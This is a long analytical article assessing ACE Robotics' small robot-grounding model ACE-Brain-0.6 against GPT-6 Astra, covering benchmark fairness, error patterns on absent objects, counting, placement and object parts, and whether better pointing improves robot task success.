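ACE Robotics' comparison is more trustworthy than a typical company benchmark. The company ran all 14 models itself with the same test software, instead of copying scores that other teams had obtained under other conditions. For each test, it gave every model the same prompt and marked the answers with the same program, using the metric that the test's creators had defined. The technical report also includes unfavourable results, with Astra well ahead on RefSpatial, Gemini ahead on RoboSpatial, and the company's own starting model ahead on counting.

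Identical conditions can still favour one model over another. ACE-Brain-0.6 learned from millions of examples to answer in exactly the format the software expects, such as a bare list of coordinates, while the other models have to pick up the format from the prompt. RynnBrain-8B, an Alibaba model for robots, scores 70.00 on RoboSpatial but only 11.70 on PixMo-Count, where every other model but one scores at least 78. It seems more likely that the software could not use most of RynnBrain-8B's answers than that the model cannot count up to ten objects. Yu and colleagues had similar trouble in their own comparison and marked some scores as unreliable because the prompt or the answer-reading program might be at fault. Astra's scores show no sign of a failure on that scale, but a format mismatch could easily lower them by a point or two.

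The limit on answer length may also affect the scores. Answers could use up to 128 tokens on every test except PixMo-Count, where the limit was 1,024 because answers can list many points. But some PointArena questions also require a point on every object. If each digit, comma and bracket takes one token, a point such as [412, 655] uses about ten tokens with its separator, so an answer can fit about a dozen points. A model that labels its points or writes an introductory sentence would run out sooner. ACE-Brain-0.6 does neither, so the limit is least likely to affect its answers.

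How much Astra could reason before answering matters more. Users can adjust its reasoning effort, but the technical report does not specify the setting used. Some APIs count hidden reasoning towards the output limit, in which case 128 tokens would leave very little room for it. Astra's score of 80.14 on RefSpatial, the best of any model, shows that the conditions did not severely impair its performance, but they may have lowered its scores.

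The tests also measure single answers, without tools or a second look. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that well-designed software around the model, with examples in the prompt and enough time, can bring Astra close to the maximum on many separate robot benchmarks. In ACE Robotics' own experiments, Astra folded a T-shirt with two robot arms by writing a program to separate the shirt from the background by colour, then using the outline to calculate the fold. Astra can't work this way in a pointing test that allows only one short answer. But ACE-Brain-0.6 also answers without reasoning or tools, and robots often need answers quickly, so the test is a reasonable comparison of the models' quick answers.

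The training data give ACE-Brain-0.6 a further advantage. The team excluded the test images but trained the model on the same kinds of task as the tests: pointing at free space, counting, finding parts and judging spatial relations. This won't matter to a robot developer who needs those skills, but it means a specialist is being compared with a generalist on tasks the specialist was trained for. Other specialists in the table had similar advantages and did much worse, so familiarity with the tasks cannot explain the whole result.

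The team also measured every release of its dataset on the same seven tests and tracked how particular additions affected particular scores. If those results influenced which data went into the next release, the final scores would be somewhat higher than on new tests of the same kind. Astra's scores would not have this bias. An eighth test not used during development would have been a useful check. RobotGrounding could not fill that role because ACE Robotics wrote its questions to follow the categories in its own training data.

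The models answered at a temperature of 0.2, which leaves some randomness in the output, and the technical report doesn't mention repeated runs. Yu and colleagues averaged ten runs for their own model and three for most of the other models they tested themselves. Repeated runs would show how much of a one-point gap comes from that randomness, though they would not make the tests any larger.

### Outside results

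No outside group appears to have published a test of ACE-Brain-0.6. The nearest thing to an independent check is Yu and colleagues' evaluation of Astra, which overlaps with ACE Robotics' on two tests. They set Astra's reasoning effort to "High", and it did considerably better:

| Test | Astra, according to ACE Robotics | Astra, according to Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RefSpatial, all 277 items | 80.1 | 84.8 |
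| RoboSpatial, free-space questions | 53.4 | 65.7 |

The 84.8 combines the scores that Yu and colleagues give for the 200 main items and the 77 extra ones. If these two results replaced ACE Robotics' own, Astra's average would rise by about 1.3 points and ACE-Brain-0.6's lead would shrink from 1.73 points to 0.45. Astra's scores on the other five tests might also rise or fall if it reasoned more.

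This calculation mixes two set-ups, so it gives only a rough idea of the effect. Yu and colleagues' prompts or scoring don't seem to be more generous, at least for RefSpatial, because Qwen3.5-9B scores about 51 in their evaluation and 57.76 in ACE Robotics'. Astra's higher score is therefore probably due to something specific to Astra, and the reasoning setting is the obvious candidate.

Yu and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome, since they were promoting their own small grounding model, GroundingPI. It averaged 73.68 across 34 tests, against 71.54 for Astra. (Astra's Avg-7 is also 73.68, by coincidence.) Both studies found that a small model with specialised training can reach about the same average as Astra on grounding tests, while Astra remains clearly ahead on RefSpatial, which involves long chains of spatial relations.

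An independent test of ACE-Brain-0.6 would be fairly easy with the API. The seven public tests have about 3,100 questions in total, and a researcher could run ACE-Brain-0.6 and GPT-6 Astra on all of them several times, with Astra at more than one level of reasoning effort.

Such a test could also check the API announcement's claim of faster answers than Astra's, which came without timings, hardware details or Astra's settings. The claim is plausible, since ACE-Brain-0.6 is small and gives a short answer without reasoning first. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, ran Astra as a robot controller in more than 2,000 trials and concluded that its delays hinder practical use. But their system had Astra plan and correct whole movements, which takes much longer than pointing at a cup.

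A fair comparison would also measure Astra's speed and accuracy at the same reasoning setting. More reasoning would probably make Astra slower and, judging by Yu and colleagues' results, more accurate. If ACE Robotics timed Astra at high effort but tested its accuracy at low effort, ACE-Brain-0.6 would look better overall than it would against Astra at any single setting.

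## Which questions each model gets wrong

ACE-Brain-0.6 and GPT-6 Astra have similar average scores, but they fail on different questions. Astra does better when a description combines several spatial relations or when the model has to mark every object of a kind. ACE-Brain-0.6 does better at finding the part of an object to hold and at noticing that a requested object isn't there.

The table shows the breakdown *ACE-Brain-0.6* gives for three public tests. The third row is calculated by subtracting the first two rows from each model's overall RefSpatial score.

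| What the model has to do | Test and question type | Questions | ACE-Brain-0.6 | GPT-6 Astra | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object from its relations | RefSpatial, location | 100 | 73.0 | 77.0 | −4.0 |
| Find a free spot from its relations | RefSpatial, placement | 100 | 75.0 | 84.0 | −9.0 |
| Handle new combinations of relations | RefSpatial, extra items | 77 | about 66 | about 79 | −13 |
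| Judge a relation | RoboSpatial, configuration | 123 | 83.7 | 86.2 | −2.5 |
| Judge whether an object fits | RoboSpatial, compatibility | 105 | 84.8 | 76.2 | +8.6 |
| Point to free space | RoboSpatial, context | 122 | 62.3 | 53.4 | +8.9 |
| Find a whole object | RoboAfford, object reference | 114 | 93.0 | 92.8 | +0.2 |
| Find a part of an object | RoboAfford, object affordance | 124 | 91.9 | 84.7 | +7.2 |
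| Point to free space | RoboAfford, spatial affordance | 100 | 77.9 | 70.8 | +7.1 |

Each row has so few questions that the gaps have standard errors of about 3 to 7 points, and every gap is less than twice its standard error. The gap on RoboSpatial's free-space questions could even reverse, since Astra scored 65.7 on them when Yu and colleagues let it reason more. The rows are more useful together, especially where results on RobotGrounding, the company's own test, show a gap in the same direction.

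### Objects that are not there

On RobotGrounding, ACE-Brain-0.6 is much better than Astra at recognising that a named object is absent, or that no object has the requested attribute. Astra often points to something anyway, while ACE-Brain-0.6 more often misses objects that are present.

If someone asks a robot for a red cup and there is none, a model that points to something anyway sends the gripper to the wrong object. Later steps may not catch the mistake, because the grasp itself can succeed. *InstructMove* (2026) describes such errors in the VLA π0.5, in scenes that contained both the right object and look-alikes. In 15 of 18 failures, the robot lifted an object that shared an obvious feature with the target. For example, when told to get a "yellow lemon", it went for a yellow lotion bottle.

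A false "none" makes the robot stop while the cup is in plain view. This is usually the less serious error, since the robot can move its camera and look again, or ask for help. But in some tasks it is the more serious one. If a robot has to check that a hob is clear before switching it on, overlooking a tea towel is far worse than a false alarm.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) lists instructions that a robot should decline, which include those that refer to missing objects and those with ambiguous references. ACE-Brain-0.6 can output "none" when an object is missing, but its answer formats don't allow clarifying questions when a reference is ambiguous, such as when "the cup" could mean any of several cups.

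A test needs both present and absent objects to reveal these opposite errors. Here are two invented models that each answer 100 questions:

| | Correct when the object is present (50) | Correct when it is absent (50) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, which points too readily | 48 | 36 | 84 |
| Model B, which says "none" too readily | 40 | 44 | 84 |

A and B have the same total score. If every object were present, as in most of the public tests, A would score 96% and B 80%. If every object were absent, A would score 72% and B 88%. Testing equal numbers of present and absent objects shows this difference, but it doesn't predict how the models would perform in a home. If 19 of 20 requests there were for objects that are present, A would be right about 95% of the time and B about 80%.

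These questions could also account for ACE-Brain-0.6's whole lead on RobotGrounding. The lead is 2.32 points averaged over 14 groups, or about 32 points in total. If absent objects and absent attributes each form one group, a lead of about 16 points on each would be enough.

ACE-Brain-0.6's tendency to miss things may be a side effect of learning to say "none". In *Teaching MLLMs to Say No*, Yang, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained VLMs on 2,000 examples, half of them about absent objects. Supervised fine-tuning, the method ACE Robotics used, made the models better at saying "none" when the object was absent, but they also said it more often when the object was there. Two other standard methods had the same drawback. The team thinks this happens because saying "none" is much easier to learn than drawing an accurate box around an object. If so, balancing the training questions between present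 and absent objects is not enough to prevent the problem.

Their remedy is reinforcement learning that penalizes wrong refusals. When the object is present, a good box scores 1, a poor box 0 and an answer of "none" −1. ACE Robotics' loss has no such penalty. This reward scheme may suit a benchmark better than a robot, because it ranks a badly placed box above a wrong refusal, and a robot would act on the box.

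Another option is to have a second model check the first. *Grounding the Ungroundable* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) combines a VLM that answers questions with another that checks, without seeing the answer, whether the thing asked about is in the image. On a test where 27% of the questions were about something absent, this system scored 54.65. The best published system, which used GPT-5.4 with SAM 3, scored 45.53, and most of the difference came from the questions about absent things. A developer could try pairing Astra with ACE-Brain-0.6 in a similar way. If Astra pointed to a cup and ACE-Brain-0.6 answered "none", the robot would have a reason to look again before moving.

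False pointing may also become less common as models improve. In an example from Google DeepMind (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 pointed to a wheelbarrow that was not in the picture, while version 1.6 correctly ignored requests for a wheelbarrow and a drill. This is only one picture, chosen by the developer. Version 1.6 is also no longer current, as Google's *Gemini Robotics ER* page directs users to ER 2.

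### Marking every object

ACE-Brain-0.6 leads on the RobotGrounding questions whose answer is a number, but it trails Astra on those that ask for a point on every object of a kind. It may therefore count the bottles on a table correctly but fail to mark them all.

Marking is harder partly because one missed or extra point fails the whole answer, both on RobotGrounding and under *PointArena*'s rule. If extra points were allowed, a model could avoid missing anything by covering the image with a grid of points.

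Small differences in reliability therefore grow with the number of objects. If a model marks each object correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all n objects right with probability pⁿ:

| Chance of marking one object correctly | 5 objects | 10 objects | 15 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 97% | 86% | 74% | 63% |

A two-point difference in accuracy on each object becomes a 23-point difference on a complete set of fifteen bottles, so Astra's lead on complete sets could come from a small advantage on each object. Questions that ask only for the total are easier to get right, since errors can cancel out.

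Many VLMs have trouble recognising that an object is absent or finding every object that matches a description. In *EPIC-Bench*, Shan, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 89 models and found that the ones they analysed counted almost as well as people when there was exactly one target, but much worse when there were none or several. They blame training datasets such as RefCOCO, in which a description usually has one target. Models trained on such data tend to pick out only the most prominent object.

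ACE Robotics' training data do include complete sets, but adding more answers with many points did not help on PointArena. The training loss may be partly responsible, along with incomplete labels, the frozen encoder and the unnumbered list of points. If a point takes about ten tokens, an answer with fifteen points has about 150. Nearly all of these are parts of coordinates, and only the token after each point determines whether the list continues. A model that would stop one bottle too early can therefore still predict almost every token correctly. More such samples would then mainly train it to write coordinates and do little to train it to finish the list.

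How to fix the failures depends on whether the wrong answers have too few points, too many, or the right number with one in the wrong place. ACE Robotics has not published that breakdown. Shan and colleagues compared five other models, and four counted at least slightly better when they also had to draw boxes around the objects. This suggests that having to locate objects doesn't generally make models miscount, so misplaced points are worth checking for.

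### An empty patch is not always a place to put something

On RefSpatial, Astra leads by 84 to 75 on finding free spots and by 77 to 73 on finding objects. ACE Robotics attributes the gap on free spots to its training labels, which mark empty regions of a 2D image. Putting something down also requires a surface underneath and enough clearance on all sides.

Suppose a camera looks straight down at a table from 0.9 m and has a focal length of 900 pixels. One pixel then covers 0.9 m / 900 = 1 mm of the tabletop. The robot has to put a round pan, 240 mm across, to the right of a kettle. The bare strip between the kettle and the edge of the table is 300 pixels, or 300 mm, wide.

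- As a free-space answer, any point in the strip is correct.
- For the pan to miss the kettle and rest entirely on the table, its centre must be at least 120 mm from both the kettle and the edge. That leaves a band 300 − 240 = 60 mm wide, a fifth of the strip.
- With a safety margin of 30 mm on each side, the band shrinks to nothing but a line down the middle.

A model whose points were spread evenly over the strip would score 100% on the 2D question, but four out of five placements would hit the kettle or overhang the edge. The floor visible beyond the table is also empty and to the right of the kettle, but a pan released there at table height would fall.

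In a side view, an object hovering in front of a shelf can look as though it is resting on the shelf, because the gap runs along the line of sight. *VoxProg* (2026) gives this as the reason for checking contact and collisions in 3D instead of relying on how a placement looks in an image.

The several thousand placement questions that ACE Robotics added had no effect, even though their correct areas were computed exactly from the outlines of objects in the image. This fits the company's explanation, since even a perfect 2D outline contains no measurement of depth or height, but there may also have been too few questions to make a difference.

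Training on 3D data had a large effect in a much smaller experiment. *EmbodiedStudio* (2026) asked a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model for the 3D coordinates at which to place an object on a crowded work surface. The model chose the requested half of the surface in all 21 test cases, but met the support requirement in only 4 and the clearance requirement in 7. After training on 44 recorded placements, it met all three requirements in 14 cases, up from 3. The support result is less relevant to ACE-Brain-0.6, because the test allowed a height error of only a few millimetres, and a robot with a depth camera would measure the height. The clearance result is more relevant, because a depth reading at one point doesn't show whether the whole object will fit.

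Programs can generate such training data in large quantities. *ReRef-3D* (Martin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) produced 33,826 placement instructions for simulated tabletops. For each one, software proposed a position, checked that the object would stay on the table without hitting anything, moved the object there, and checked that the new scene matched the instruction. The scenes contain only simple shapes on a flat surface, so real kitchens would need more elaborate checks.

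Missing 3D data probably don't explain the whole gap. Astra also leads on RefSpatial's object questions, which don't involve placing anything, and its largest calculated lead is on questions with new combinations of relations. ACE-Brain-0.6 scores higher on the free-space questions in Where2Place and RoboSpatial. Those tests need fewer reasoning steps than RefSpatial, so long chains of relations may be as much of an obstacle for ACE-Brain-0.6 as depth.

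An experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that processing depth and getting intermediate steps right both matter. Their two-billion-parameter model scored 53 on RefSpatial, compared with 40 without its depth encoder and 48 without training rewards for correct intermediate steps. ACE-Brain-0.6 has no depth encoder and does not write out intermediate steps, so better placement labels would address only part of the problem.

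### Parts, fit and relations

On RoboAfford, the two models score the same at finding whole objects, but ACE-Brain-0.6 leads by 91.94 to 84.7 when the target is a part, such as a handle, a difference of about nine questions out of 124. Its training data includes outlines of object parts, which probably helped.

Other models also have difficulty locating parts of objects. In Shan and colleagues' main comparison, the model with the highest overall score, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 30.4 on finding the area to use for a task and at least 48.8 on every other type of question. The scoring exaggerates this weakness because it compares a rectangular box with an exact outline. Even a perfect box around a curved handle includes the gap in the middle.

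ACE-Brain-0.6 is also better at judging whether an object fits in a given place, scoring 84.76 against 76.2. This is surprising because its free-space labels ignore the object's size, though its training data also include 3D sources. The task is easier than placement in one respect, since the model doesn't have to choose the place. The score also doesn't distinguish a wrong "yes", which can lead to a collision, from a wrong "no", which leaves a usable space empty.

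Astra scores slightly higher at judging relations, such as whether one object is to the left of another. Its lead of 86.2 to 83.74 is a difference of three questions, too few to mean much alone, but Astra also leads on the RobotGrounding questions that identify the target by a relation.

Astra still makes mistakes with both object parts and spatial relations, as two illustrated failures in *ACE-Brain-0.6* show. Asked which part of a mug to grip in order to lift it, Astra put its point close to the handle but just outside the correct area. Asked for free space in front of a steamer, it put its points on a cutting board to the right. Both answers score zero, but a grasping program that searches near the first point might still find the mug's handle. A search near the second set of points would not correct the error, and the robot would put the object on the cutting board.

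## Whether better grounding makes a more capable robot

All of ACE-Brain-0.6's published scores come from questions about images, but ACE Robotics built it to help robots act. The company's reasoning in *ACE-Brain-0.6* can be set out as four claims:

1. GPT-6 Astra can do many robot tasks, partly because it is good at finding the relevant places in an image.
2. Pointing and counting tests measure that skill.
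3. More and broader grounding data improve the skill in a small model.
4. Such data therefore strengthen the perception that robots need for general operation.

Avg-7 rose by almost ten points after fine-tuning, which is good evidence for the third claim. The fourth claim could mean only that the training data give a model better spatial perception, which robots can use, or, more ambitiously, that robots using the model will complete more tasks. Robot developers care mostly about whether robots complete more tasks, and the scores on images don't establish that.

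### Two tasks that Astra carried out

The company's case for the first claim rests on two tasks that Astra performed as the controller of a robot.

In one, Astra had to place a loaded fruit basket on a black sponge. It selected points along the basket's rim and at the corners of the surface where the basket was to go. Using images from a calibrated depth camera, it then fitted the rim and the supporting surface in space, which gave it the centre of each in the horizontal plane. The difference between the two centres is the distance the basket has to travel:

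Δ = c(sponge) − c(basket)

In a made-up example, a basket centred at (120, 340) mm and a sponge centred at (420, 300) mm would give a movement of 300 mm along one axis and −40 mm along the other. Astra planned coordinated arm movements from its estimates and checked the basket's position again during placement.

In the other task, Astra folded a T-shirt into a square. The sides were already tucked in, so only the length had to change. Astra wrote code that separated the shirt from the background by colour, traced the outline and projected it onto the assumed plane of the cloth. The shirt measured about 363 mm by 300 mm. To make it square, Astra had to fold up a strip at the bottom as deep as the difference:

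- depth of the fold: d = 363 − 300 = 63 mm
- movement of the hem: 2d = 126 mm

The hem moves twice the depth of the fold because the strip turns over. The fold line is 63 mm above the hem's old position, and the hem ends up 63 mm above the fold line, so it moves 126 mm. (The technical report gives about 125 mm, probably from unrounded measurements.) After the arms let go, Astra traced the outline again to check the result.

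Both tasks depended on measurements from the image. If Astra had measured the shirt as 373 mm long, it would have folded up 73 mm and produced a rectangle of 290 by 300 mm. But Astra also worked out which geometry each task required, wrote the code, planned the arm movements and checked its own work. ACE-Brain-0.6 might have supplied the points on the basket's rim, but not the rest.

The T-shirt is also a weak example for the second claim, that pointing tests measure the relevant skill. Astra got the outline from a colour filter, and none of the seven public tests measures how well a model can write such a filter. The basket is a better example, although fitting a shape to many points makes an error in any one point matter less than it would on most pointing tests.

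Two chosen successes can illustrate how a task depends on grounding, but not how much. ACE Robotics could measure this by repeating the basket task many times, keeping Astra's plan the same and shifting its points by known amounts. If shifts of a few pixels caused many failures, better grounding would help a lot. If the robot still succeeded after much larger shifts, improving something else would help more.

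Success at a task isn't always a sign of good grounding either. *Spa-Bench* (2026) describes tests of VLAs on a real robot in six tabletop tasks. All three fully tested models succeeded less often when the spatial arrangement differed from those in training, and learned associations with particular objects also influenced what the robot did. A robot that always reaches for the left-hand cup will succeed when asked for that cup, even if it doesn't understand "left". This is less of a concern for Astra's two tasks, where the points and calculations are on record.

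### Giving a robot the right point

The technical report contains no robot trials of ACE-Brain-0.6, so any evidence that better grounding makes a more capable robot has to come from other models. The most favourable results are from experiments in which a robot received a target point along with its instruction.

In *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in simulated homes, with instructions to, for example, reach for the second tool from the left. They based their VLA on the design of π0.5 and used Qwen3.5-4B to process images and language. One version received only the camera images and the instruction. Another also received a copy of the main camera image on which the simulator had marked the correct target with a dot.

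The team tested both versions on 469 episodes with new layouts and with spatial relations that reversed those in training. The dot raised the share of completed tasks from 27.9% to 44.8%. A looser measure, which also counts unfinished attempts that were clearly heading for the right target, rose from 41.6% to 60.3%.

The simulator's dots were always correct, which no real grounding model can match. When Qwen3.5-4B placed the dots, the score on the looser measure rose to 48.8%, achieving about two-fifths of the gain from perfect dots. In a separate test, that model had put its point on or near the target only 46.6% of the time. A more accurate pointing model should recover more of the gain, which is an argument for ACE-Brain-0.6. But better pointing can only help so much, because the robot failed to complete more than half of the tasks even with perfect dots.

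A further 700 episodes used layouts from the training data but asked for a different object. The robot committed to a wrong target in 70.0% of them without a dot and in 43.9% with a correct dot. It had learned to link a familiar scene with a particular movement, and it often made that movement even when the dot marked another object, which no improvement in grounding would fix.

Dots may also reduce the need for robot demonstrations, which are slow to collect. With correct dots and 30% of the demonstrations, the robot completed 34.5% of the tasks with new layouts, more than the version without dots completed with all the demonstrations.

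Chen, Huang and colleagues also compared Qwen3.5-4B's pointing accuracy on each of the 14 tasks with the robot's success on the same task. For the version with dots, the rank correlation was 0.70, where 1 would mean that the tasks were in exactly the same order on both measures. This does not show that better pointing leads to better action, because the simulator placed the dots in those runs, so the model's pointing errors could not have misplaced them. More likely, some tasks are hard for both the model and the robot, for example because the objects are small or close together. With only 14 tasks, the 95% confidence interval is also wide, from roughly 0.3 to 0.9.

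*Pointing-VLA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain on physical robots. Its grounding model extends Embodied-R1, the predecessor of one of ACE-Brain-0.6's competitors. When the model guided a π0.5 policy, the success rate across three visual settings rose from 52.7% to 80.7%.

That trial compared guidance with no guidance, so it doesn't show how much a better grounding model would add over a worse one. A simulated experiment by the same team comes closer to showing this. One component of the grounding model outputs a single point, and another outputs a heat map of where to make contact. The robot completed 70 of 96 attempts when it used the heat map for picking up and the point for putting down, compared with 56 for the next best combination. The form of the spatial information evidently matters as well as its accuracy, and ACE-Brain-0.6 doesn't output heat maps.

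How a model outputs its answer can also affect its speed and reliability. Chen, Li and colleagues read coordinates directly from the model's internal state, which took about 0.45 seconds per question. Embodied-R1, which writes its answers as text, took 3 seconds, and one answer ran to 4,053 characters without a usable coordinate. ACE-Brain-0.6 also writes text, but its answers are short and follow a fixed format, so it should largely avoid both long delays and unusable answers.

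A simple calculation shows what a better point is worth to a robot that acts on it directly. Suppose the point is correct with probability g, the rest of the system succeeds with probability s when it is, and a wrong point always causes a failure. The task then succeeds with probability g × s. Here g rises from 66% to 75%, roughly the change in Avg-7 from fine-tuning:

| Success of the rest of the system | Task success at g = 66% | Task success at g = 75% |
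|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 45% |
| 95% | 63% | 71% |

Better grounding helps more when the rest of the robot works well. By the same formula, ACE-Brain-0.6's 1.73-point lead over Astra would add less than two points of task success, even with a perfect arm. Real tasks may not follow the formula closely, because some pointing errors do no harm and a task with several targets gives grounding several chances to fail.

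### Building a robot policy on a grounding model

Developers can also turn a VLM into a VLA by training it further on robot movements. The finished VLA never outputs a point, so grounding can help only through what the model learned before this training.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), from Tsinghua University and Alibaba, tested this directly in *VLM4VLA*. They put different VLMs into the same simple policy, which added less than 1% new parameters, and trained each one on the same robot data. All the tests were in simulation.

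One of their experiments closely resembles ACE Robotics' fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 1.43 million samples of RoboPoint's data, nearly as many as the 1.54 million used for ACE-Brain-0.6. The fine-tuned model's pointing improved by about 20%, but a robot policy built on it did no better than one built on the original model on Calvin, a test in which a robot tries to complete chains of five tasks. None of the other fine-tuned versions beat the original either, including RoboBrain 2, whose training covers pointing, planning and trajectories.

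This is the strongest evidence against the ambitious reading, but it covers only one way of using a grounding model. Training on robot movements changed all of the VLM's parameters and may have erased some of its new pointing skill. RoboPoint's synthetic scenes are also less varied than ACE Robotics' data. A system that sends ACE-Brain-0.6's points to a motion planner would avoid both problems.

Zhang and colleagues traced much of the difficulty to the vision encoder, which ACE Robotics left unchanged. When they froze the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B during robot training, the average number of completed tasks per chain fell from 4.06 to 2.82.

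In another experiment, they first taught Qwen3-VL-4B to predict robot movements from real images, then built a policy on it with the encoder frozen. When the encoder was also frozen in the first stage, success on the SimplerEnv simulated test was 28.0%, barely above the 27.6% without that stage. When the encoder could change in the first stage, success was 45.7%. The first stage taught movements rather than pointing, so the result may not apply fully to ACE-Brain-0.6. But it suggests that ACE-Brain-0.6, whose encoder is the same as Qwen3.5-9B's, may be little better than the Qwen model as a basis for a VLA.

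Such comparisons depend heavily on the choice of test. KosMos-2, an older and much smaller model that is good at grounding, scored highest of all the VLMs on SimplerEnv, at 60.4%, but lowest on Calvin.

In ACE Robotics' earlier paper on ACE-Brain-0.5, Gong and colleagues show a robot that uses grounding to locate an object and bring its arm close, then switches to an end-to-end policy for the final movements. This division is sensible because the policy can correct small errors in the approach as the camera gets nearer. But the demonstration has no success rate, so it doesn't settle whether better grounding makes a more capable robot.

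The same paper reports that its policies averaged 98.2% on LIBERO and 82.3% on SimplerEnv, both of which are simulated tests. It doesn't compare policies that differ only in grounding. ACE-Brain-0.5 does slightly worse than the untuned Qwen3.5-9B on Avg-7, but its policy variant had the highest SimplerEnv average in the team's comparison, so a VLA can do well on such tests even if the model it's built on doesn't have an outstanding grounding score.

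### Rival designs

How much a robot gains from ACE-Brain-0.6 depends on how the robot's developers divide the work. The model fits best as the specialist that finds the relevant places, in a system where a general-purpose model decides what to do and conventional software moves the arm. ACE Robotics has described general and specialist models as complementary, which is a more modest position than its headlines about beating Astra.

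With this division, the specialist can be small and fast, developers can replace it without retraining the planner, and anyone investigating a failure can check whether the point was wrong. The main drawback is that information gets lost between the parts. A point doesn't include the model's confidence, for instance, and the planner has to send the right query.

Chen, Huang and colleagues tested a system of this type on the same 469 episodes. Language models wrote Python programs to control the simulated robot, and every program could call the same movement commands and perception tools, including a pointing model. Each language model could revise its program over ten practice episodes per task before the test.

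| Model that wrote the program | Headed for the right target | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66.1% | 51.4% |
| GPT-6 | 61.2% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 3 | 50.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.1% | 5.1% |

The two best models completed slightly more tasks than the VLA with perfect dots, which completed 44.8%. A general planner with a separate pointing tool can evidently compete with a trained robot policy. But the results depended heavily on the planner. Qwen3.5-9B, the model ACE Robotics started from, completed about a ninth as many tasks as GPT-6 with the same pointing tool. Most of its attempts ended before the robot had committed to any object, and better pointing would do little for a robot with such a weak planner. The experiment used the same pointing tool throughout, so it doesn't show how much a better one would have helped the stronger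 planners.

A second design uses one general model for everything, as in Astra's two tasks. The model that measures the shirt also has the information about what the measurement is for and can check the fold afterwards, so no information is lost between models. However, a large model that reasons at each step may be too slow for quick corrections.

ACE-Brain-0.5 attempts the same idea in a small model. Gong and colleagues had earlier argued for a spatial foundation shared across different machines. Here they extend that argument to different skills, namely perception, planning, movement and monitoring. The main obstacle is again that training on one kind of task can undo progress on another. To address this, they train separate experts, merge them and then briefly train the merged model.

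The results suggest that combining skills in a model of this size still weakens some of them. On one test of following directions through a building, the unified model reached the goal 57.4% of the time and a version specialised for navigation 62.2%. On another, they were about equal, at 63.8% and 63.6%. Several driving scores also fell from ACE-Brain-0 to ACE-Brain-0.5, in one case from 58.8 to 44.7. A much larger model may be able to combine all these skills without such losses, but these figures are fair evidence in favour of specialists among small models.

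End-to-end VLAs are a third option. They can adjust their movements many times during a single reach. This suits tasks such as wiping or inserting a plug, where the right movement depends on what happens on contact and can't be described in advance by a list of points. Their weakness is that the choice of target is hidden and may depend more on learned habit than on the instruction, as in the familiar layouts where the simulated robot often went for the wrong object.

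World models could help where grounding falls short, for instance by predicting that a pan will tip if the robot sets it at the edge of a table. But that prediction only helps if it is about the right pan, so a system built around a world model would still need some form of grounding.

These designs can also be combined. The real-robot gain from 52.7% to 80.7% came from a hybrid in which a grounding model guided an end-to-end policy. If such hybrids become common, a small, accurate grounding model will have a clear role even without planning tasks or controlling the arm.

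### Knowing which step comes next

Even perfect grounding doesn't measure a robot's progress through a task. *ACE-Brain-0.7*, the report on the company's next model, gives the example of a robot that has to put a block in a bowl and the bowl in a microwave. The robot opens the microwave door but fails to reach the bowl. A grounding model could locate the block, bowl and door correctly in every image, but the robot also has to detect that the block is not yet in the bowl, or it may close the door on an empty microwave.

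The report distinguishes a task's structure from its state. The structure is the list of steps and their order, which a model can often work out from general knowledge. The state is which steps are done, under way, failed or not yet started, and a model can learn that only by observing.

To test this, the team took recordings of people working in kitchens and asked what should happen next at two different moments of the same recording. The question and the answer options were identical, but the right answer had changed. A model that ignored the images would give the same answer twice and could never get both right. There were 114 such pairs:

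| | First moment correct | Second moment correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.4% | 42.1% | 15.8% |
| Task-only variant of ACE-Brain-0.7 | 68.4% | 71.1% | 54.4% |

The variant in the second row learned only from questions about tasks, without the grounding data. Based on its separate scores for the two moments, Qwen3.5-9B would have got both right about 20% of the time if its successes were unrelated. It did so less often, which suggests that it tended to repeat an answer when the situation had changed.

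On a separate set of 842 questions that asked for the next step of a task, the full ACE-Brain-0.7 scored 52.1, against 39.0 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 34.7 for Astra. When the models had to write a complete plan, ACE-Brain-0.7 came last of the three with 67.7, behind Opus at 77.8 and Astra at 74.5. Astra also beat it on another test of choosing the next step, by 84.6 to 76.8.

The grounding data seem to have contributed little to keeping track of a task. Compared with Qwen3.5-9B, the task-only variant gained 13.9 points on judging the state of a task and 26.1 on predicting the next step. The full model, which also trained on the grounding data and a smaller amount of other material, gained 14.0 and 27.0. One nine-billion-parameter model can learn both grounding and task tracking, but training on one doesn't appear to improve the other much, at least as these tests measure them.

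ACE-Brain-0.7 also answered "yes" too readily in a set of 100 questions about whether actions had succeeded or could go ahead, a weakness that could matter on a real robot. When the right answer was "no", it was correct only 31.0% of the time, compared with 69.0% for Astra and 78.6% for Opus. In one recording from the set, a robot making coffee tried to take the cup from the machine but ended up holding a different one, and ACE-Brain-0.7 classified the step as a success. To catch the mistake, a model has to recognise that the cup in the gripper is not the one that was in the machine, which takes both grounding and a memory of the earlier images.
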